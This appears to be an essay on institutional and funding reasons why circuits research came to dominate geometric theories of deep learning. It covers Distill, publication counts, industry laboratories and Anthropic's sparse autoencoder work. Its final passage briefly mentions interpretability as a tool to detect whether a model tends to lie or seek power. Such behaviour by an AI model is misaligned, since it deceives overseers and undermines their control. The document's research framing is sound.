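# Institutional and funding reasons for the dominance of circuits research over geometric theories of deep learning

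## What are circuits research and geometric theory?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network and why the network produces its outputs. Circuits research and geometric theory are two approaches to it. Circuits research looks for meaningful properties that a network represents internally and traces the connections between them. Geometric theory treats the network as a mathematical function and studies how that function divides and bends the space of possible inputs. Circuits research got its name in 2020, when researchers at OpenAI began a series of articles in the online journal *Distill*, and it has since become much more prominent within interpretability than geometric theory. It is hard to tell how much of that prominence is due to its results and how much to money, jobs and venues. A first step is to define what each programme does and how its size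 could be measured.

### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and passes them through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. In many networks, it then applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result, called the neuron's activation, goes to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Since people don't choose the final values by hand, they don't know in advance what role a given neuron will end up playing.

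The basic unit of circuits research is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents internally. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) formally defines a feature as a direction in the network's activation space, or a particular mixture of activations. One of the paper's examples is a curve detector in an image classifier.

A much simplified example shows how such a detector can arise from simpler parts. Suppose that three neurons in an early layer respond to three neighbouring patches of a picture, with activations e1, e2 and e3. The first has an activation of 1 when its patch contains a rising edge, the second when its patch contains a flat edge, and the third when its patch contains a falling edge. Otherwise each activation is 0. A neuron in the next layer gives each of them a weight of 1 and has a bias of −2, so its activation is ReLU(e1 + e2 + e3 −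 2). An arch activates all three edge detectors, and the result is 1. A straight horizontal line activates only the middle one, so the sum is −1, which ReLU turns into 0. Two edges out of three also give 0. The later neuron therefore detects a curve, and its weights show why.

The three edge features, the curve feature and the weights that join them form a circuit. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe circuits as the smallest parts of a network that perform a given task, with neurons as the nodes of a graph and weights as its edges. In a real vision model, the curve detector would feed into neurons that detect more complex shapes. Researchers can test a proposed circuit by experiment. If they show the network an arch but force e2 to zero, the curve detector's activation should drop from 1 to 0. If it does not, the explanation is wrong.

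Single neurons rarely match single features this neatly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites many findings that one neuron often responds to several kinds of thing, which researchers call polysemanticity. A widely discussed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, could stand for "curve", "fur" and "wheel". The network could then read each feature by projecting the point representing a picture onto that feature's arrow and applying ReLU. When the picture contains only a curve, the reading for "curve" is 1 and the other two are −0.5, which ReLU turns into 0, so three features fit into two dimensions without error. When curve and fur appear together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, so the scheme works only while few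 features are present at once. Interference is smaller in high-dimensional spaces, which have room for a great many arrows nearly at right angles to one another.

### Linear regions

A geometric theorist would say that the same curve detector divides the three-dimensional space of edge activations along the plane e1 + e2 + e3 = 2. The output is zero on one side of the plane and e1 + e2 + e3 − 2 on the other. If each activation ranges from 0 to 1, the possible inputs form a cube, and the plane cuts off the corner where all three equal 1, which a human might call "curve."

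Every ReLU neuron in the first hidden layer of a network makes a flat cut of this kind through the input space. With two inputs the cut is a line, with three a plane, and with more a hyperplane. All the cuts together divide the space into regions, and within any one region the same neurons are on and the same neurons are off. This has a useful consequence. Write the network as f(x) = V·ReLU(Wx + c) + e, where W and V are tables of weights and c and e are lists of biases. For inputs in region r, ReLU merely multiplies each entry by 1 or by 0, so a fixed matrix D_r with ones and zeros on its diagonal can take its place. The network becomes

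f(x) = V D_r (Wx + c) + e = A_r x + b_r, with A_r = V D_r W and b_r = V D_r c + e.

So inside each region, the whole network is one fixed linear map plus a constant. This remains true with more layers, since the same substitution works at each one, though a later layer's boundaries bend wherever they cross those of an earlier layer. The description does not apply to the attention layers of a language model, because they multiply activations by one another.

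Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* that a classifier with ReLU or any other piecewise linear activation function is mathematically equivalent to a set of linear classifiers. Each linear classifier applies in one convex polytope, a flat-sided region defined by linear inequalities. Their method, OpenBox, uses the coefficients of the local classifier to explain a decision, so two inputs in the same polytope always receive the same explanation.

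Chu and colleagues' paper appeared two years before circuits research had a name, and it openly proposed linear regions as an alternative to hidden neurons for interpreting networks. They granted that analysing neurons yields useful qualitative insight, but argued that it gives little quantitative or actionable understanding of the network as a whole. A circuits researcher could reply that nobody would learn from a perfect list of linear maps, one for each region, that the network had found a curve. Much of the scientific disagreement between the programmes is about whether exactness or intelligibility matters more in an explanation.

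Geometric theorists also count regions, as a measure of how complicated a function a network can compute. A classical theorem holds that n hyperplanes cut d-dimensional space into at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. For one layer of three neurons with two inputs the sum is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. Drawing the lines one at a time shows why. The empty plane is one region, and the first line makes it two. The second line crosses the first and makes four. The third line meets the other two at separate points, which divide it into three pieces, and each piece splits an existing region, for a total of seven. Three neurons that can each be on or off have eight possible patterns, so one pattern never occurs: the three lines enclose a triangle, and no point in the plane lies on the opposite side of all three lines from that triangle.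 The count rises steeply with size (a layer with no more neurons than inputs can reach 2ⁿ regions), which makes it hopeless to list the regions of a large network one by one.

### Splines, topology and a confusing name

Spline theory extends this idea. A spline is a function made by joining simple pieces, and engineers have long used splines to fit smooth curves through data. ReLU is a simple spline, the larger of two straight lines, and feeding layers of such functions into one another produces a spline in many dimensions. In a textbook spline, the engineer chooses in advance where the pieces meet, whereas training a neural network moves the boundaries and changes the slopes at the same time, so the partition depends on the data. Within a region, each row of A_r can be read as a template for a class, and the score for that class is the inner product of the input with the template, plus a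 constant.

Researchers who take the topological view ignore exact distances and angles and study how the data are connected. For example, if a ring of blue points surrounds a disc of red points, no straight line separates the colours. No continuous, reversible deformation of the plane will change that, because the red disc will still be inside the blue ring. To separate the colours, a network has to lift the disc into a third dimension or fold the plane so that different points land in the same place. ReLU can fold the plane because it sends all negative numbers to zero. These researchers count the separate pieces and the holes in each class, layer by layer, to see where the network simplifies the shape of the data.

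Geometric deep learning is a separate programme from both circuits research and geometric theory, despite its similar name. It involves designing networks that respect a known symmetry or structure. A graph neural network, for example, gives the same answer about a molecule whatever order its atoms are listed in. The aim of geometric deep learning is to build better networks, whereas geometric theory is meant to explain existing ones. The distinction matters when comparing funding and publication venues because geometric deep learning is a large field. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) analyses 80,814 papers from five leading conferences between 2017 and 2025, and graph neural networks rank among the five largest topics across those conferences. Counting those papers, or the grants behind them, as geometric theory would overstate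 how much research and funding it has had.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind the *Distill* series, coined the phrase "mechanistic interpretability", which now names the wider field and community that grew out of circuits research. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) distinguishes four ways people use the phrase.

In its narrow technical sense, "mechanistic interpretability" means research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, the intermediate steps that explain how its input produces its output. Saphra and Wiegreffe's example is a language model that is given "ABABA" and predicts "B". Some of the model's components, called attention heads, locate an earlier "A" and, in combination with other heads, attend to the letter after it. The broad technical sense includes any research that describes a model's internals, meaning its weights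 or activations, with or without a causal claim. The narrow cultural sense covers any work from the mechanistic interpretability community, and the broad cultural sense covers all interpretability research in AI, especially research on language models.

The comparison depends greatly on which of these meanings is used. Chu and colleagues were doing mechanistic interpretability in 2018 in the broad technical sense, since their polytopes follow from the on-or-off states of hidden neurons, but not in the narrow cultural sense, because no such community existed yet. Sharkey and colleagues try to keep to a technical sense, reserving the term for work on how a model solves a general class of problems. They distinguish this from work on why a model made one particular decision and from attempts to build models that are simple from the start, but acknowledge that the usage also has cultural reasons.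 The organisers of the 2024 workshop on the subject at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) stayed closer to the term's origins, describing the field as reverse engineering, often using weights and activations, to identify circuits.

### How large is each programme?

Circuits research prevailed only among programmes that try to explain how a network works inside, where it came to set the vocabulary and attract the newcomers. It did not become a large part of machine learning, or even of the general effort to explain AI systems. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, a database of scholarly publications, and found 1,963 items for "explainable artificial intelligence" in 2024 and 23 for "mechanistic interpretability".

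Three counts give some idea of the growth. Khanbayov and Kurban assigned papers to topics using keywords from titles and author-supplied lists. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka counted publications that matched the phrase. Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026), who chaired the programme of the field's main workshop, published its submission figures in *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*.

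| Year | Papers on "mechanistic interpretability" at five conferences (Khanbayov and Kurban) | All papers at those conferences | Share | Web of Science items (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka) | Workshop submissions (Arditi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – | 8,733 | – | 3 | – |
| 2023 | 13 | 12,121 | 0.11% | 9 | – |
| 2024 | 27 | 14,399 | 0.19% | 23 | 143 (ICML) |
| 2025 | 100 | 19,800 | 0.51% | – | 320 (NeurIPS) |
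| 2026 | – | – | – | – | 801 (ICML) |

The conferences were growing, so the share is a better guide than the raw count. It rose almost fivefold between 2023 and 2025. Part of that rise reflects a broader trend, since "interpretability" as a general topic reached 4.4 times its 2022 level in the same data. Khanbayov and Kurban attribute the demand for mechanistic interpretability to the spread of large language models, reasoning that pressure to understand models grows as they become more consequential. If they are right, some of the growth had little to do with the field's results or its backers.

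The workshop figures need more caution because, as Arditi and colleagues point out, submissions to the major AI conferences are also growing roughly exponentially, and AI writing tools have probably increased the workshop's total. Single-author papers, which tended to contain more AI-generated text than average, rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026. Without them, submissions still grew more than fourfold, from about 130 to about 600, so spam alone cannot account for the rise, although multi-author papers can also be machine-written.

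The workshop's attendance and its selection by ICML, like its submissions, are signs of its standing. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, their proposal for the 2026 edition, that the 2025 edition drew more than 600 attendees. ICML then chose the 2026 edition as one of 44 workshops from 247 proposals.

There seems to be no comparable series for geometric theory, whose papers are hard to count partly because they share no distinctive label. "Spline" is common in statistics and computer graphics, "topology" often means only the layout of a network, and many authors file their work on linear regions under expressivity, the study of which functions a network can compute. The figures above therefore show that mechanistic interpretability grew quickly, but not how many times larger than geometric theory it became. Its visibility makes it reasonable to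 judge that it is the larger of the two within interpretability, but doesn't support a specific ratio, and geometry and topology have had workshops of their own.

The counts for mechanistic interpretability also have errors, some of them systematic. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report that searches miss relevant papers that do not use the phrase or appeared only on blogs and forums ("exclusion"), and include unrelated work by biologists and engineers who use the same words ("broadness"). Exclusion was worst in the early years. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that until mid-2023 the community shared most of its research on forums such as LessWrong, in chat groups and at invitation-only meetings. When the same people began to submit to conferences, the databases recorded growth that partly reflected a change in where they published.

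Relabelling is the most serious distortion. Researchers had been studying the insides of language models for years before the mechanistic community arrived, and Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how many of them later adopted its label, at a time when students and funders were looking for "mechanistic" work. One example is probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier on a network's activations to find out whether they contain some piece of information, such as a word's part of speech. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that probing is older than mechanistic interpretability and that authors now often class it as a mechanistic method. A probing paper could thus go uncounted in 2019 while a near copy of it counted in 2025. The early totals are therefore also too low, and research appears to have grown faster than it did.

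Some geometric work has also come to be labelled mechanistic interpretability. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* won first prize at the 2024 workshop. In the same year one researcher, whose post Saphra and Wiegreffe cite, remarked that the mechanistic interpretability community was rediscovering "manifolds with non-trivial topologies", which are curved shapes with holes or loops. Such work concerns the shape of a network's internal representations, not the partition of its input space, so it is at most related to geometric theory. But in a keyword search it still counts as mechanistic interpretability. Geometric ideas may therefore seem to have lost ground partly because some of them are now studied under another name.

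### Merit and advantage

Scientific merit and institutional advantage are competing explanations for the dominance of circuits research, and their definitions should not settle the matter in advance. Scientific merit is a research programme's ability to explain, predict and control real networks, judged separately from its resources. Institutional advantage is growth that comes from money, jobs, venues, tools or prestige and that would have occurred even if a rival programme had produced equally good results. A list of grants cannot establish institutional advantage by itself, since a funder may have funded circuits research because its results were better.

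How to judge the merit of these approaches is debatable. Sharkey and colleagues hold that people understand a network's decision-making when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve a practical goal with it. Chu and colleagues asked for exactness, meaning that the explanation is mathematically equivalent to the network, and consistency, meaning that similar inputs receive similar explanations. Linear regions are exact by construction, while a circuit found in a large model is usually an approximation, but circuits could easily do better on the practical test. Defining merit as explanation, prediction and control favours practical usefulness. This is defensible for a field that hopes to make real systems safer, though a geometric theorist might fairly object that circuits researchers helped to set the criteria.

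Merit and institutional advantage also reinforce each other. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that work from the AI company Anthropic often becomes a focus for the whole mechanistic community. Their example is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of candidate features. Anthropic published promising results in 2023, and a rush of papers from other groups followed, prompted both by the results and by Anthropic's reputation. Each group that joined made the method easier for the next to adopt, because there was more work to build on and a larger audience for new papers. Economists call this increasing returns, and it can turn a small early lead into a lasting one, whether the lead began with a better idea or a better-funded laboratory. It also makes neglected programmes hard to judge, since a programme that few people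 work on produces few results, and from outside that looks much the same as a programme that does not work.

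## What did the journal Distill do for circuits research?

Circuits research first appeared publicly in *Distill*, so the journal may have given it a small early lead that later grew. *Distill* had well-connected backers, an unusual format and many readers for its size. But its two founding editors also helped start circuits research, so it takes care to separate what the journal did for them from what they would have achieved without it.

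### Founding and backers

Chris Olah and Shan Carter launched the journal *Distill* in March 2017, when both worked at Google Brain, an AI research group within Google. Their launch announcement described the journal as an independent organisation and named OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research, the research arm of the start-up investor Y Combinator, as collaborators (Carter and Olah 2017, "Distill"). All three had people on the steering committee. Andrej Karpathy came from OpenAI, which announced the journal the same day (Brockman and Karpathy 2017, "Distill"), and Shakir Mohamed came from DeepMind (DeepMind, "Distill"). Michael Nielsen, who presented the journal on Y Combinator's blog, came from YC Research.

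Olah wrote on his personal blog, colah (2017), that he had come to fear that explaining other people's discoveries did not count as proper research. He wanted a journal to make this work a real academic contribution. He also wanted a neutral place to publish, because a personal blog gives most of the credit to its owner and a company's blog excludes outside collaborators.

*Distill* published interactive web pages, while conferences and most journals publish PDFs. One diagram in *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid* let readers hover over a network with a memory and watch its attention move between stored values. Some articles also linked to notebooks, web pages of live code that readers could run and alter. In a review of the first year, the editors of *Distill* (2018) counted more than a million unique readers for 12 papers. Over 6,000 people had opened the notebooks,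 about 3% of those who viewed the articles that linked to them. The papers averaged 23 citations, though the editors conceded that it is easier to publish only influential work when a journal publishes so few papers.

The editors, all unpaid volunteers, also put a lot of work into articles. In 2018 they estimated that mentoring could take 20 to 80 hours per article, and in *Distill*'s closing statement (2021) they recalled spending more than 50 hours on some early ones, redesigning diagrams and improving the prose. This can't have helped circuits research much directly, since the editors dropped the mentoring policy in 2018, before the Circuits thread began. The thread's authors hardly needed mentoring anyway, since they included Olah and Carter.

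The backers also funded a prize for clear explanation, which was legally separate from the journal and open to work published anywhere. *Distill* listed an endowment of $125,000 from Olah, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jeff Dean of Google, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose causes include reducing risks from advanced AI. Olah and Open Philanthropy gave $25,000 each. Each award was to be $10,000. Open Philanthropy's *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning* estimated a 60% chance that the prize would go ahead equally well without the foundation's money, and noted that better interpretability was not a major consideration in the grant. By August 2018 the editors had received 59 submissions but made no awards. The prize shows who supported *Distill*, but it did not subsidize circuits research.

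Kent Anderson, a publishing executive, doubted that the journal was independent. In *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2018), he counted 26 authors, 21 of whom worked for Google. Editors accounted for 12 of the 26, with Olah counted six times and Carter five, once per article. Google owned the web domain, and Anderson could find no record of *Distill* as a separate legal entity. A reply on downes.ca dismissed The Scholarly Kitchen as largely an advocacy blog for publishing companies. Anderson had a professional interest in conventional journals, but his counts don't depend on it.

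### The Circuits thread

In their 2018 review, the editors worried that *Distill*'s standards encouraged authors to hold results back until they were mature, and hoped to publish more short articles on narrow topics. The Circuits thread acted on both points. It ran from March 2020 to April 2021, according to its successor, the Transformer Circuits Thread. A thread was a collection of short articles and expert comments on one subject, with a Slack channel where people could discuss the work and join in. The organisers compared the format to a cross between a Twitter thread, an academic workshop and a book of essays, and admitted that it might turn out to be terrible.

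The Circuits thread in *Distill* was about InceptionV1, an image classifier with about 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to study one by one. On the thread's page, the organisers invited anyone to suggest an article in the Slack channel and told newcomers to ask there for a small project. Earlier contributors decided what to include, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only if they disagreed. Distill published nine articles in the thread, with a warning to treat the content as early, exploratory research.

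Circuits work suited this arrangement unusually well, partly because much of its evidence is visual. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which opened the thread, showed the 5 × 5 grid of weights that connects an early curve detector to a later one. The positive weights lie along a curve, which a reader sees at a glance in a picture but would probably miss in a table of 25 numbers. The findings also came in pieces too small for an ordinary machine learning paper, such as a study of a single family of neurons, and later pieces built on earlier ones. One article sorted the neurons of the first five layers into groups, another examined the curve detectors among them, and a third used the weights to explain how the network builds those detectors.

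Olah and colleagues wrote that some interpretability researchers worried that others saw their work as too qualitative to be scientific. They answered that the discovery of cells had been qualitative too, and that claims about small circuits are falsifiable, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. Reviewers who expected a benchmark score might not have accepted this argument. *Distill* reviewed submissions for clear communication, integrity and a contribution to the field's discussion, and openly sought unusual work.

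The thread's invitation was genuine, but the thread was less open in practice than the invitation suggests. Six of its nine listed authors also wrote *Zoom In*, and all six worked at OpenAI. The channel brought in outsiders as critics and contributors. *Branch Specialization* (Voss et al., 2021) thanks participants for remarks on a first draft, among them Ben Egan, who is also on the thread's author list, and Patrick Mineault, who suggested a comparison with the visual cortex. Matthew Nolan, a neuroscientist at the University of Edinburgh, commented on the draft and then wrote a published response with his student Ian Hawes. They asked whether tuning the units in each branch separately would improve performance, and warned of major differences between brains and artificial networks. Their response is thoughtful and friendly, and does not dispute the finding.

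### Why the editors stopped

On 2 July 2021 the editors announced a one-year hiatus, which later became indefinite. They had founded *Distill* believing that a journal would win academic credit for explanations, interactive articles and visualisations, and that more researchers would then produce them. They no longer believed either. In their experience, more liberal institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, while conservative ones were not persuaded by *Distill*'s status as a journal. The main obstacle for authors was that these articles required a lot of effort and a rare combination of scientific and design skill, which a journal could not supply.

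The editors also described conflicts between their roles. They mentored authors whose work they might later have to reject. Their help sometimes amounted to co-authorship, which would have disqualified them from judging the article. Critics accused the editors of corruption and self-promotion for publishing their own articles in the journal, so the editors held back several pieces they thought readers would value. They defended such articles as one of the good things about *Distill*, and suspected that satisfied readers outnumbered the critics but stayed silent. By then several volunteers had burned out. The editors concluded that most papers would do better if self-published.

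This testimony counts against the idea that *Distill* made circuits research prevail by giving it academic standing, but it comes from interested parties. Olah and Nick Cammarata, two of the statement's four drafters, had leading roles in writing the Circuits thread, and the view that journals add little suited tired editors who wanted to publish their own research without being accused of favouritism. They were, though, giving up a belief that had motivated years of unpaid work. Three years earlier they had written that *Distill* served the community primarily by legitimising unconventional research. A more serious weakness is that they gave no data on how institutions had treated *Distill* articles. They were also answering a narrower question than this section's, because a journal can attract readers and recruits to a research programme even if hiring committees give its articles no weight.

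*Distill* probably did do that. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) still used the InceptionV1 work as its main example of the approach and called the researchers "the Distill team". For these two philosophers, at least, the journal had become part of the programme's identity. But they also wrote that the work was gaining momentum in industry while academic attention was still limited, which fits the editors' account of institutions that had not changed.

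Circuits research may have owed its audience as much to Olah, the editor, as to the journal. He reported that readers had opened the articles on his blog more than two million times before *Distill* launched. Publications on mechanistic interpretability were also still rare a year after the Circuits thread ended. They grew steeply only later, with research on language models, which the thread had not studied. *Distill* published a second thread in the same format, on self-organising systems, and that subject appears to have stayed much smaller. The journal gave circuits research a name, a memorable set of examples and a place to meet collaborators, but something else must explain most of the later growth.

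### Did Distill keep geometry out?

The contents page of *Distill* lists two editorials and 30 other entries. None of the 30 is about linear regions, splines or topology. Two introduce graph neural networks, which belong to geometric deep learning rather than to geometric theories of deep learning. Olah or Carter helped write 13 of the 30, including the Circuits thread and several articles on what image classifiers and other models represent internally. Someone who learned about interpretability from *Distill* would therefore have read about features and circuits many times without reading about polytopes.

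That is not evidence of exclusion. *Distill*'s submission guidelines covered machine learning in general, and the editors praised Gabriel Goh's article on momentum, a method for speeding up training, for how it explained a mathematical argument about eigenvalues. Olah was also familiar with the subject, having written about the topology of neural networks on his blog in 2014. A partition of the plane into linear regions would have made a good interactive diagram, with boundaries that shift as the reader changes a weight.

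Geometers more likely did not submit. According to the journal's guidelines, an article often took over 100 hours. A theorist could publish a proof as a PDF without any animation, so writing for *Distill* meant much more work for an uncertain reward. Nobody outside the journal can fully check this explanation, because *Distill* published the reviews of accepted articles but let authors decide whether to share the reviews of unpublished ones. *Distill* also published only thirty articles in five years, too few to cover most of machine learning, so the absence of any one subject proves little. Still, self-selection could have given circuits research an advantage even if the editors treated every submission fairly.

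### Publishing without a journal

Olah and Carter later moved to Anthropic, where the interpretability team publishes the Transformer Circuits Thread on its own website. The team said it aimed to reverse engineer transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, and credited the *Distill* thread as its inspiration. The site mixes papers with short notes, exercises and software, and some of it is very informal. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the team asked readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and said some were minor points unlikely ever to become papers. In the thread's *Transformer Circuit Videos*, the team warned viewers that errors were very possible.

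Other researchers used LessWrong, a discussion forum where AI risk is a common subject, and the Alignment Forum, its more selective companion site. GreaterWrong's *Transformer Circuits*, an index of LessWrong posts, includes Neel Nanda's guide to activation patching, a way of testing which activations cause an output. The guide has 50 points from readers' votes and five comments. Another entry, which links to a paper hosted elsewhere, has 33 points and six comments. These numbers are small, and votes reflect readers' interest more than whether they checked the work, but the forums put new work in front of people likely to build on it.

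*Distill*'s guidelines allowed one to four weeks for a first assessment and roughly one to three months for peer review, and by 2021 the exhausted editors admitted that they had become much slower. A team with its own website can publish a half-finished idea the same day, but nobody outside the team decides whether it should be published. Outside review had already weakened at *Distill*, where earlier authors controlled entry to the Circuits thread, and it weakened further when the thread's successor moved to a company's site. That move also gave up the neutral venue that Olah had wanted in 2017.

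How much the loss mattered depends on what review would have caught. The *Distill* editors doubted that review finds many errors and thought informal comments from colleagues were often quicker and more useful. Olah and colleagues credited the neuroscientist Brian Wandell with making their work much stronger by pressing them on their methods in 2019, with no journal involved. But authors usually choose their informal critics, and the editors listed as one benefit of journal review that it can push groups at different institutions to engage with each other's criticism. Without it, a geometric theorist who thought features were the wrong unit of analysis could not say so in a referee's report, and no editor could make the circuits authors reply. Geometric theorists could build websites too, but few could have started with the readers Olah had been gathering since he started his blog.

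## What did industry laboratories add?

Olah worked on circuits as an employee of several companies, which paid salaries that *Distill* and the forums could not. According to 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021), he spent four years at Google Brain, led OpenAI's interpretability team until December 2020, and then helped start Anthropic, a company focused on large models and safety. He had no university degree, so a university would have struggled to offer him a permanent research post, however good his work was.

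Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and co-founder, recalled in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that the founders decided to make interpretability central to the new company and to focus it on language models. Nobody knew yet whether the approach would work on such models. In the 2021 interview, Olah guessed that the largest circuit his field had carefully understood had 50,000 parameters. The largest language models had hundreds of billions, at least two million times as many. The founders' commitment therefore looks like an institutional advantage, since it came before the results on language models that might have justified it. They did have some evidence from image classifiers. But Amodei calls Olah a friend, and there is no sign that the founders compared circuits with rival programmes.

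The commitment also continued when progress stalled. The team soon found simple mechanisms for copying and for continuing a sequence, but most neurons were too polysemantic to interpret, and Amodei wrote that this blocked progress for a while. The team's first sparse autoencoder results came only in October 2023, on a one-layer language model. A doctoral student facing the same obstacle would have had good reason to change topic.

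Anthropic's interpretability team had 18 members by June 2024 and wanted at least five more senior engineers and two managers, according to *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024). That is a large group for research on one problem, though small for a technology company.

### DeepMind, OpenAI and Goodfire

Neel Nanda, who previously worked at Anthropic, leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team. The team belongs to a wider safety group that had between 30 and 50 people in 2024, depending on who is counted. The team's own size is harder to establish. Its December 2025 strategy statement, Nanda, Engels and colleagues' *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, lists eight authors, but that list may not match the team's membership. One of the eight, Callum McDougall, was also an author of Anthropic's main sparse autoencoder paper in 2024, so the laboratories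 shared people as well as ideas.

OpenAI continued interpretability research after Olah left. In 2023 ten researchers, including Nick Cammarata and Gabriel Goh from the *Distill* circle, published a method for using one language model to explain the neurons of another. Another group released a tool for debugging transformers in 2024. Cammarata later joined Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire in 2026 about an acquisition or partnership, and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work.

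None of the three large laboratories appears to publish what it spends on interpretability. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, reports that Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025. It gives two estimates of annual investment in the whole field, $75–150 million and $50–100 million, which suggests that outsiders know little about the total. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was investing in interpretability start-ups, but gave no amounts.

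### One production model

The best documented example of what a laboratory can supply is the work of Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic was selling at the time. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token at each layer by a long list of activations, x. The researchers took these lists from the middle of the model and trained the autoencoder to approximate each one as a sum:

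x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

Here b is a constant, F is the number of features in the dictionary, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ measures how active that feature is. Training adjusts the dictionary to make the following quantity as small as possible, on average over the data:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + f_F‖d_F‖)

The first term penalises inaccurate copies, and the second penalises feature activity so that few features are active at once. The weight λ sets the balance between them. In the finished autoencoders, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the sums accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

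The computation needed to train a dictionary rises with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. Templeton and colleagues ran many smaller experiments to find the best way to divide a given amount of computation between the two, and then trained dictionaries of three sizes. Many of the features were "dead", meaning they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens.

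| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Features left (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in this model. That figure counts every feature in the largest dictionary. About 12 million of them were active in the test, although some of the others may respond to things too rare to appear in the sample.

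Anthropic has said that the data for the earlier one-layer model consisted of 100 billion data points and took up 100 terabytes. The engineers had to shuffle the data points so that the autoencoder would not learn patterns from their order. At first they split the work into jobs that each read the entire dataset, which took hours and eventually days. They then wrote a version in which each job reads only its own share, shuffles it and distributes it across many files. Further passes do the same to those files until each batch fits into one machine's memory. Anthropic conceded that this method was not novel, but the research could not continue until somebody had built it.

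*Scaling Monosemanticity* has 26 authors, and some of the contributions it lists are software engineering. Some authors split the autoencoder across several chips, some built a system to manage interdependent computing jobs, and others made visualisations that could handle millions of features. The paper also acknowledges the teams that trained Claude, ran the computing cluster and recruited the staff.

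Even at Anthropic, Templeton and colleagues thought that they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, and that finding them all would take much more computing power than training Claude took. They did not disclose the model's size and left the units off some graphs, partly for competitive reasons, so outsiders cannot work out what the project cost.

### What a university could not do

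University researchers could not have repeated the experiment even with enough money, because Anthropic lets outsiders exchange text with its models but does not give them the weights or activations. Many researchers elsewhere study models whose developers publish the weights, but they cannot check whether Claude has the features that Anthropic reports.

Anthropic contributed scale, but the method came from elsewhere. Templeton and colleagues trace it to work by Bruno Olshausen and David Field in the 1990s on how the visual cortex might represent images. Olshausen, Yann LeCun and two co-authors applied a version of it to transformers in 2021, and a separate group published results on sparse autoencoders at about the same time as Anthropic did. Amodei recommended interpretability to academics because much of it does not need huge computing resources. Scale still mattered for the programme's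 standing, because the main worry about sparse autoencoders in 2023 was that they might not work on state-of-the-art models, and only a company with such a model could test this.

Industry laboratories have a reason to prefer circuits research even if geometric theory is equally good. Nanda and colleagues list their team's comparative advantage as one factor in choosing problems. A company's comparative advantage is in work that needs engineers, computing power and private models. Proving a theorem about linear regions needs none of these, so a company gains little by employing the theorist instead of reading the paper. A geometric theorist might reply that computing region counts and partitions for real models would also need a good deal of engineering, if someone funded it.

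The imbalance extends well beyond interpretability. In *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that almost 70% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. The share of papers at leading conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020, and industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Pay is part of the reason. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (2026) puts the median salary of American professors of philosophy, political science and economics at between $80,000 and $124,000, and reports that a junior research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Those aren't machine learning salaries, but the gap probably affects machine learning theorists in a similar way. Industry's size and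 pay explain why companies' choice of circuits had such large consequences, but they don't by themselves explain why companies chose circuits, since the same money could have hired geometers.

### Why companies paid for it

The official motive for this research was safety, and there is little reason to doubt that it was sincere. In a job advertisement, Anthropic called interpretability one of its "core research bets on AI safety". Its interpretability team planned its research around the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which at the time committed Anthropic to reaching safety milestones before it developed or released more capable models. Amodei compared the eventual interpretability tool to a brain scan that would reveal whether a model tended to lie or seek power. He wanted interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Google DeepMind (2025) also included interpretability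 in its safety plans, to make AI decisions more transparent.

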